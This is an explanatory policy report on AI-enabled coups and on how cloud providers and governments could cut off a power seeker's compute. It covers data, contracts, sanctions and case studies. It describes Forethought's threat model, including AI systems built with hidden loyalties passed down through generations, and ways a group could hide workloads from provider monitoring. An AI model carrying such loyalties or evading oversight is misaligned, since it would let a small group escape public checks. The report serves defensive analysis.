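# Cutting off rented and foreign-hosted AI compute as a check on seizing power

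## What does it mean to run AI on computers that others control?

Modern AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called compute. Most organisations that use these chips do not own them. They rent time on a cloud company's machines or pay to use a finished AI model through an online account. A cutoff is any act that ends a user's access to compute, or to a model running on it, without the user's consent. A cloud company can cut off a customer by closing an account. A government can do it by seizing a data centre, ordering a company to stop service, or refusing a licence to export chips.

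For most customers, a cutoff is a business risk. It matters politically when the customer is a power seeker, meaning a person or small group that is trying to gain illegitimate control of a state and relies on AI to do so. A power seeker would need a lot of compute. Unless the power seeker owned the chips, buildings and power supply, other people could in principle switch its AI off. Whether they could do so in practice, and soon enough to matter, depends on law, contracts and engineering as much as on politics.

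### The argument from dependence

Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people, both during the seizure and for years afterwards. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained how coups work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce that they have won. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Citing Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson says that military coups depend on what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters must convince them that everyone else has already joined. A tenth of the army can be enough if the other nine tenths cannot tell what their comrades think. The new rulers still need cooperation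 after they take power. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana met such wide discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

Sufficiently capable AI could remove much of this need for other people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than the systems that existed at the time. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its systems and have each generation pass them on to the next, until the army or the civil service adopts one. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects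 (those building the most advanced systems), heads of state and military officials. They also write that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

Those copies would not strike, resign or talk to journalists, but they would need chips and electricity for as long as they worked. A power seeker who no longer needs ten thousand clerks and soldiers still depends on the people who own, run and repair the data centers, and any of these people might refuse.

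How reliable this check is depends on who can cut off the compute. Refusal by a large workforce is slow and hard to organise, but a large workforce is also hard to buy off. The managers of a cloud company can act on a single decision, so a single threat or bribe may be enough to stop them. In some cases, the person who controls the compute will be the one seeking power.

Several of the safeguards that Forethought recommends involve compute. AI companies should share information about who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that outsiders can notice a small group using an unusual amount. Their contracts with governments should include terms of service against misuse, with technical means of enforcement, since a government cannot rewrite such terms on its own. Armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's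 systems does not affect every weapon. However, this makes a cutoff a weaker check, because a ruler with four suppliers can lose one and carry on. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to power, but argues that many plotters are opportunists who may never begin if they see no easy opening.

### Chips, weights, training and inference

These chips are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

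Developers use accelerators for training, which produces a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), and for inference, which is running that model to do work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's computing.

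Training and inference expose a group to cutoffs differently. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move because thousands of accelerators work in lockstep, and inference as easier because an operator can run copies of a model in several places. A group cut off halfway through a training run may lose access to a rare facility. A group cut off afterwards still has the weights if it kept a copy beyond the provider's reach, and needs only enough accelerators elsewhere to run them. But an AI workforce consists of inference, so it stops when the machines stop, even if the group still has the weights.

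### Five layers of dependence

The bottom layer is the supply of chips and repairs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Only a few parties can therefore withhold new accelerators: the designers, TSMC, and the governments that license exports. Their refusal alone does not stop chips that a group has already installed, but it keeps the group from adding more, and the existing machines wear down without replacement parts or technicians. Scarcity makes a refusal harder to get around, because a group that lost its place in the queue would be competing with everyone else for too few chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, since additional factories take years to build.

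Accelerators are useless without a building that can power and cool them. Large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each. OpenAI's machines together drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of 1.5 million American homes. Air cooling alone becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which Cruzes describes as common in GPU clusters, so these sites also need liquid cooling. The building's owner, the electricity company and the host state (where the data center stands) can each shut a site down. This method is crude because every customer in the building loses service along with the power seeker. The lost capacity is also slow to replace. In Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of where companies choose to build, the time needed to get electricity mattered more than energy costs or tax incentives.

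The next party is the operator, the company that runs the data center or its cloud service. It may own neither the building nor the chips, but its staff have the keys and the administrators' passwords. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A ruler may own every rack in a data center and still rely on a foreign company's engineers to keep it working. That company must in turn obey the law of its home state, where it has its headquarters. An operator can also compete with its customers. SpaceX, for example, develops its own AI models and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

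Many users rent computing from an operator through a contract and an account. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A provider can suspend one customer without interrupting service to others, which makes the account the most precise place to apply a cutoff. However, the provider has to know whom to suspend, and it sees only part of what its customers do.

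The last arrangement is the model service, in which a customer who doesn't hold the model's weights pays to send requests to a model that someone else runs. The developer can close the customer's account or withdraw the model. Sometimes two companies share this power, because a cloud provider may run a developer's model on its own machines and sell access to it, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines in such arrangements. An order to the developer alone might therefore leave the model running.

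A group's exposure depends on how far up this stack it buys. A group that pays for a model service depends on all five layers, even if it never learns where the machines are. If it rents accelerators and runs its own weights, it no longer needs the model service but still depends on the other four layers. Owning the accelerators also removes the need for a cloud account, but the group must then find a building, a power supply, skilled staff and spare parts.

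### Four kinds of power seeker

The layers bear very unequally on different people. Four cases cover most of the range, and three of them correspond roughly to the plotters whom Forethought considers likeliest. (A military official who turns on his own government would depend on much the same machines as the head of that government, with less legal authority over them.)

| Power seeker | Controls already | Others can withhold |
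|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company that rents compute | The weights and the model service | The cloud account, the machines, buildings and power, new chips |
| Head of a government | Territory, police, and legal authority over companies at home | Foreign chips and services; the cooperation of companies, courts and staff at home |
| Foreign ruler buying US technology | Land, power supply, sometimes the chips | New chips and repairs, US operators, US models |
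| Outside group renting capacity | Money, perhaps a copy of some weights | Every layer |

Some heads of AI companies do rely on rented compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. The head of such a parent company would have no outside owner who could cut off access to that hardware, so a cutoff would have to come from the state, chip suppliers or the company's own staff.

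How easily a head of government can be cut off depends on the country. A US president has legal authority over the US companies that make up most of the industry. The leader of a middling power may control the police around a data center but have no say over the software inside it. A foreign ruler who buys US technology, as Gulf governments do for their large data center projects, has the local control of a host state but needs continuing goodwill from American companies and officials. An outside group is the easiest of the four to cut off once somebody has identified it, so the check is strongest against the actor that Forethought worries about least.

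### Where compute stands and who controls it

Under international law, a state may claim authority over what happens on its territory, and most data centers fall first under the government of the place where they stand. But a state may also claim authority over its own nationals abroad, including companies, and an operator's home state can use that claim to reach machines in other countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted both kinds of connection across 14 layers of the AI industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, while production and operations on Swiss territory account for one. In Vietnam the pattern is reversed, with one position for its companies and four for its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone gives a government control.

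Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far the location of data centers diverges from control over them. During 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. For each project they looked for an operator, defined as a company that ran the facility or provided cloud services, not one that only supplied money or hardware.

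US firms operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported use in AI, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese firms operated 8% of all projects, or 5% by value, mostly inside China. The team could tie only 11% of the value to other domestic operators. Many of these governments had presented local data centers as a way to gain independence from foreign powers, but foreign companies often operated the most expensive ones. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used US designs.

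The gap between 18% and 48% is large enough that even considerable error would not erase it, but the exact shares are uncertain. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and world AI compute has multiplied since then. Few projects disclosed how many accelerators they had, so the team used investment as a proxy for compute, although a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries. The sample probably misses much of what China has built. Most importantly, the team could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, representing 36% of the value, partly because the sample included planned facilities with no announced operator.

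Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's compute US law might reach. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives about 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead gives about 80%. Both calculations treat every unidentified operator as non-American. If US firms run the same share of the unidentified value as of the identified value, about three quarters, the total rises to nearly 90%. Including the missing Chinese data would lower it. These figures measure the compute over which Washington could assert a claim. Whether a claim leads to machines being shut down depends on Washington's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreement with the host state.

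Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia than the other four are. These figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they do not cover every owner.

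The location of AI compute is almost as concentrated. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a usable component, so analysts can use customs records to follow them from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method and estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Counting chips without adjusting for their speed raises China's share to about 18%. Smuggling makes the Chinese figures less certain than the American ones.

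Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its location. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the sixty-odd largest AI data centers, three of them in China, account for about 27% of deployed compute, even counting sites still under construction. Most accelerators are therefore in smaller facilities. Orders to five companies would reach most of the world's compute, while closing a few famous campuses would leave most of it running.

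None of these figures shows who uses the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) points out that many large AI clusters are open to remote customers through cloud services, so someone on another continent may be using a machine in Virginia. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceX's AI division, through 1.19 million for Anthropic, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The five developers in that study together used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the capacity in Stanford HAI's count. Most of the rest belongs to the same hyperscalers or to smaller firms that buy the same chips.

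All five of those hyperscalers have their headquarters in the United States, so a foreign ruler or an outside group that moved from one to another would still rely on a US company. A US president who set out to hold power illegally would command the government that issues cutoff orders. A cutoff would then depend on companies willing to defy him and on courts able to protect them.

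## How can a cloud provider detect and cut off a customer?

A cloud provider can stop serving a customer without a government order, because it controls the machines and its standard contract lets it suspend an account on several broad grounds. But someone must first notice the misuse and connect it to an account, and providers know far more about how heavily their machines are used than about what customers use them for.

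### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it to send bills, plan capacity and repair faults. The finding is based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews with providers.

| Data | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? | What it can reveal |
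|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, payment cards and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it | Who the customer is |
| Billing records: machines rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all | Compute available to the customer, likely type of work |
| Cluster readings, such as power use and traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed | Type of work, compute used |
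| Chip readings: how busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in speed | Type of work, compute used |
| Code, data and settings | No | Not applicable | Which model is running, what it trained on, what it is for |

A provider can roughly estimate a customer's compute from billing records alone. It multiplies the number of accelerators by their peak speed, by the time the customer had them, and by the share of peak speed that real work usually achieves. Because a customer may divide its chips among several jobs, the total is an upper limit for any one of them. Heim and colleagues apply this method to a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. They calculate that it would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, though the same formula gives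 nearer 40,000 using the H100's rated peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. Very few customers rent on either scale, so a provider watching for large training runs can ignore almost everyone else.

A provider may also be able to tell what type of work a customer is running from how the hardware behaves. In a large training run, tens of thousands of accelerators stay busy at a steady rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. Using a public MIT collection of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs, one team built a classifier that told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Other teams came close to that accuracy on other kinds of supercomputer work, some using only power consumption. Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves,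 on standard software and a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Identifying a job is harder still when the customer disguises it.

These methods are also better suited to training than to inference, which is what a power seeker's AI workforce would use. A model planning a coup can produce the same power readings and traffic as one processing insurance claims. A provider can estimate roughly how many copies of a model a customer is running and how fast they work. Although it could not tell from these estimates what the copies were doing, it could notice that a ministry or a small company was using far more compute than its ordinary business would explain. Forethought wants AI companies to share this kind of warning.

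Reading the customer's code and data might answer that question, but providers promise not to. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), says in its customer agreement that it won't access customers' content except as needed to run the service or comply with the law. New hardware makes such promises easier to keep. The H100 and many other recent chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where code can run without the machine's owner being able to read it. Heim and colleagues hope customers will use it to prove particular facts to a provider, such as which safety test they ran on a model, without revealing anything else, but a dishonest customer could use it equally well to hide code and data from the provider.

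A company that sells access to its own model can see more of what customers do than a company that rents out bare machines, because customers' requests pass through the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign from activity in its coding tool. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and banned the group's accounts over about ten days as it worked out how far the operation extended. A group that rents accelerators and runs its own copy of a model's weights avoids this kind of scrutiny.

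### Four roles for providers, and the rules so far

Heim and colleagues want governments to treat cloud providers somewhat like banks, which must identify their customers and help stop illicit payments. They propose four roles for providers. As securers, providers protect the models and data on their machines from theft. Heim and colleagues think current defences probably stop opportunistic thieves but not well-funded experts such as state hackers. As record keepers, providers store information about who used which machines and when, so that investigators can trace an incident. As verifiers, they check what customers are doing, for example by comparing the work a customer has declared with what the machines appear to be doing. As enforcers, they refuse, restrict or end service.

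Cloud providers can enforce a cutoff much more effectively against an account than against a model. Heim and colleagues call account-level cutoffs "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and close accounts routinely. To find a particular model among customers' workloads, a provider would need access to their code or data. A provider that wants to stop a group must therefore know which accounts belong to it, including any that the group opened through other companies.

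The proposal covers companies that use their own data centers as well as those that rent, so a developer could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. However, the head of a company that uses its own data centers would be supervising himself unless someone else could see the records.

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened or maintained an account. Companies would also have had to report when foreign customers trained very large models. The government could have ordered providers to restrict access for an account or a whole jurisdiction if foreigners had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, replied that programmes to deter abuse, built on good cybersecurity practice, would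 work better than identity checks.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI on his first day back in office (Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the measure as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gives its status as "processing consultation".

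Customer checks have arrived through export controls instead. US export rules previously let foreign data centers give remote access to customers who would have needed a licence to buy the same chips, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By early 2026, the administration was already attaching know-your-customer duties to individual deals and licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A rule published that January in the Federal Register (2026) allowed certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screened out unauthorised remote users.

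The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a broader duty from 19 November 2026. Data centers must now perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership by persons in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies companies from those countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading AI developer uses.

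These rules may expose a foreign group that hides behind a shell company. They do little to stop someone seeking power at home, because they depend on where a customer is based and who owns it. An American executive or official who rented compute for an illegal purpose would pass the checks. Heim and colleagues recommended also checking domestic customers who use enough compute to build the most advanced models, but the 2024 proposal and the November rule both leave those customers out.

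### From decision to shutdown

A provider can cut off an ordinary cloud customer largely by issuing commands to the software that manages its machines. It usually starts by suspending the account. When Google suspends a project (its term for a customer's group of resources), running work shuts down, users lose access and the owners receive an email, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. If Google suspends a project's only owner, the project is suspended too. Companies that resell Google's service can suspend their own customers, for instance over an unpaid bill, from a web console or with an automated command, according to Google Cloud.

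Some cloud systems do not tie these effects together, so a provider may have to take the remaining steps separately. Revoking passwords and access keys stops the customer from giving new instructions, but a program that is already running may keep running because it may not need to log in again. The provider may also hold the encryption keys for the customer's stored files, and disabling those keys makes the files unreadable. If the customer keeps its own encryption keys, the provider can still withhold the files but cannot read them.

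A provider can end a customer's work by stopping the machines it runs on. If several customers share a server, the provider's software can halt one customer's portion. Technicians can usually switch off servers used entirely by one customer remotely, through a separate management connection. A training run then loses any progress made since its last save, and an inference service stops responding to requests.

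Blocking a customer's network access has much the same effect as stopping its machines. An AI workforce that cannot send or receive messages cannot give orders, move money or control equipment elsewhere, even if its chips are still running. A provider that is unsure whether a cutoff is justified might block the network first, because doing so preserves the contents of the machines as evidence and is easy to reverse.

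The provider also has to decide what to do with the customer's stored data. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the data for 30 days and lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve it. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. This decision could matter more than all the others to a group whose only copy of a model's weights is on the provider's disks, because if the provider withholds or deletes the weights, the group loses the model as well as the machines. Deletion also destroys evidence, so a provider that expects an investigation has reason to keep the data and block the customer's access to it.

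For a single account, each of these commands takes effect within seconds or minutes. Staff need longer, because they must establish what happened, take legal advice, find the customer's other accounts, and work out who else would lose service. If the customer is an AI company with millions of users, those users lose service too, so the decision would go to the provider's most senior managers. The provider can also choose a milder measure, and Heim and colleagues mention stopping only the suspicious workload, reducing the number of machines available, or slowing access while an investigation continues.

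### Leased buildings and customer-owned chips

The largest AI customers often have a building to themselves. The provider can still stop the machines there with the same commands, as long as it owns them and runs the management software, and it can do so without interrupting other customers. The obstacle is lost revenue, since the building earns nothing until another customer can use it.

When a customer installs its own chips in leased space, an arrangement called colocation, the landlord has no cloud account to suspend and no software on the machines. It can measure how much electricity the customer draws and, if it supplies the internet connection, how much traffic passes through. Power readings might distinguish training from other work, but the landlord would know even less than a cloud provider about what that work is for.

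A landlord can cut off a customer physically by switching off the electricity, stopping the cooling, disconnecting the fibre-optic cables or locking the doors. Without cooling, densely packed accelerators overheat and shut down within minutes. However, a customer that leases an entire building may operate the cooling and backup generators itself, with its own technicians and guards inside. The landlord would then need the electricity company's help or a court order to evict, so a cutoff that takes minutes in an ordinary cloud could take weeks.

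Ownership also determines where the accelerators go after a cutoff. A cloud provider keeps its accelerators and can rent them to someone else the next day. A customer that owns its accelerators can ask for them back and install them elsewhere, and a landlord would need legal grounds, such as unpaid rent, to keep them.

At some sites, several companies each hold some of these powers. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle supplied computing power from Nvidia chips, and OpenAI uses it. Oracle could cut off OpenAI through the system that manages the machines. Crusoe would have to act on the building, which would also cut off Oracle.

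### What the contracts allow

A provider that acts on its own initiative wants a contractual reason, and standard contracts contain many. AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds applies, including a security risk to AWS or any third party, possible fraud, a material breach of the agreement, unpaid bills and insolvency. AWS can also act if the customer's use "could subject" the company or anyone else to liability, which is a low threshold. AWS need not give notice in advance, and the customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension.

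Terminating an agreement is slightly harder than suspending a customer. AWS can terminate for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can terminate immediately if the problem that justified a suspension cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so it does not have to wait for a binding order. The agreement also requires customers to suspend any of their own users immediately if they learn that the user has broken the rules.

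Google's standard terms have offered somewhat more warning. In versions from the early 2020s, a customer that broke the acceptable-use policy had 24 hours after notice to correct the problem, although Google could suspend service immediately in more urgent cases. Google revised its terms in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' contracts. It can now suspend customers who pay by slower methods, such as bank transfer, if it reasonably judges that they may not pay, and it can terminate immediately for a breach that the customer cannot remedy. ConductAtlas also recorded an August 2026 version of AWS's agreement, which kept the same wording on material breach.

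These terms apply to ordinary customers. A company or government that spends billions negotiates its own, and few outsiders see them. ConductAtlas advises Google's business customers to check whether their own agreements provide extra notice or time to correct a breach.

A customer that believes its provider wrongly cut it off has weak remedies under the standard terms. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable services, and it caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The customer can ask a court to restore service, which is worth more to it than money. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes how the Indian oil company Nayara sued Microsoft for suspending its service in July 2025 because of EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the service just before a hearing in Delhi. No court had ruled by then, so the lawsuit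 may have been only one of Microsoft's reasons for restoring it.

The standard contract lets a provider cut off a customer on broad grounds but gives it little power to investigate. AWS can suspend an account if the customer's use might expose AWS to liability, but it has promised not to read the customer's files just to check for such use. A breach is also harder to establish when the customer is a ruler than when it is an outside group. AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids illegal activity, which would cover an outside group plotting a coup, but a head of government who dismantles the checks on his power may first change the law so that each step is legal in his own country.

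### Who noticed the misuse in four cases

Providers have several times cut off or restricted politically important customers on their own authority. The following four cases show how providers learn of misuse and how quickly they then act, although none involved an attempt to seize power with AI and two concerned ordinary websites.

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, moved its website to Amazon's servers in late November 2010 after attackers flooded its previous host with traffic. On 28 November it began to release a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. The cables were front-page news around the world, so Amazon did not need to detect anything itself. Staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon, and it removed the site on 1 December. There is no public record that Amazon warned WikiLeaks in advance.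 Amazon denied that it had acted because of the government inquiry. It said WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and could not have redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect the people they named. WikiLeaks was soon back online with a European host.

AWS gave more warning to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. For several weeks after the 2020 election, it sent Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, AWS wrote that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight the next day. It cited 98 posts and offered to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service. She noted that Parler had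 not denied being in breach, and that the contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate the account immediately for a breach. Parler stayed offline for about five weeks. AWS could read the posts that led to the suspension without inspecting anything on its own machines, because they were visible to Parler's users.

The case of the Israeli military intelligence unit is closer to what a power seeker might do, because the unit used the cloud in secret. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporters relied on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft had said just that May that a review found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people, but it acknowledged limits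 to what it could see.

Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It notified the ministry and continued its other work for it. The Guardian's report had given the unit fifty days' warning, and according to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands by the time of the announcement.

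The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. The records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. This fits Heim and colleagues' account of billing data. But Microsoft already had these records, and they helped only after journalists had explained what to look for.

SpaceX could observe its customer more closely. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to enable the service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive that month, and that soldiers found out when their connections failed. SpaceX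 called the report inaccurate. In February 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. SpaceX did not need an order from Washington to impose these limits, as Chavez points out. It controlled the service and set its terms. It could also locate the terminals, since its satellites had to direct their signals to them. Even so, SpaceX learned of the planned attack near Crimea because the Ukrainians asked for coverage.

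In all four cases, important information reached the provider from outside its own monitoring, through publication, public posts, journalists or the customer itself. That is evidence against relying on providers to discover political misuse, but the sample is small and skewed, because cases become famous when outsiders are involved. Providers also suspend many accounts for fraud, spam and stolen computing time, which show up in billing and network data, but hardly anyone reports on those suspensions. The four cases suggest that providers are weak at recognising a harmful purpose when the technical activity looks normal and the customer pays its bills.

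Secret misuse of this kind is discovered mainly when insiders disclose it. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit because some people who knew about the project described it to reporters. A power seeker who had replaced most of his staff with AI would leave fewer people able to disclose misuse, and the provider's own engineers might be among the last who could.

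## How can a government order a provider to stop service?

A cloud provider that discovers misuse may still hesitate to act, because the customer pays well, might sue or is itself a government. A legal order takes that decision away from the provider. Orders from the provider's home state have the widest effect. If US law forbids Microsoft to serve a customer, Microsoft must stop serving that customer from its data centers in Dublin and Singapore as well as Virginia, or risk heavy penalties. A sanctions order also overrides anything the provider has promised in a contract, as Chavez points out.

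The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why only a few states have much of this power. Networks for payments, data and communications tend to form around a small number of hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny its rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information about everyone who uses the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The state also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub's owners.

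Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, both to gather information and to cut off service. The US Treasury was already using SWIFT's data when the New York Times disclosed the practice in 2006. In November 2018, under pressure from US sanctions, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, which Christakis notes the EU publicly regretted. Five American hyperscalers hold a similar position in AI because they own most of the world's AI compute.

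Chavez calls the power to disable a service the kill switch and the power to obtain data the long arm. Providers seldom know what a customer's machines are doing and cannot solve this problem alone, but the long arm could help. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can make an American provider produce data that it holds abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they can compel it to help secretly monitor foreigners overseas. (Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection under existing approvals continues into 2027.) Officials could use this data to link a group to its accounts and then order the provider to close them. Encryption might protect the customer's files, but it generally does not hide records of who used which service and when.

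### Sanctions and export controls

The US government cuts off foreigners mainly through sanctions and export controls. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president declares an emergency, the Treasury lists a person or company, and American firms may no longer do business with them. Export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone supplies US technology. Commerce can define the restriction by destination, by use, or by class of user, including nationality, so unlike most sanctions it can cover people and companies the government has not named.

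Sanctions and export controls overlap in practice. In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut off its design software for everyone in Venezuela to comply with a US sanctions order, then restored it within weeks under a licence. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of named parties that need a licence to receive US technology. Rudolph (2025) writes in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How* that the president could extend export controls to some products made abroad with American technology.

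A sanction against a group seeking power leaves other customers alone, but officials must know whom to list, and the group may rent its machines through companies that nobody has connected to it. An export control can cut off users whom officials have never heard of, but it can also cut off a great many innocent users.

Neither IEEPA nor export control law fits an American who plots to seize power at home. An emergency under IEEPA must concern a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and export controls govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign persons. To cut off its own citizens, the US government would need ordinary criminal law and its powers as the state hosting the compute, or informal pressure on the companies that supply those citizens.

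Threatening a sanction can sometimes have the same effect as imposing one. In February 2026, the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was already fighting a Swiss order to revoke its licence. MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation the next day, and the Treasury never finalised the proposal.

### The International Criminal Court and Nayara

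The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email account, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never suspended service to the court. Microsoft then told the British Parliament that the ICC had decided to disconnect Khan.

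According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate. Journalists had by then reported that Microsoft warned the court it would lose all service unless it cut Khan off. If that is right, Smith's statement was true of the court as a whole but left out the threat that led to Khan losing his account. Although the sanction named only Khan, it put the whole court's email at risk because he and the court shared a provider.

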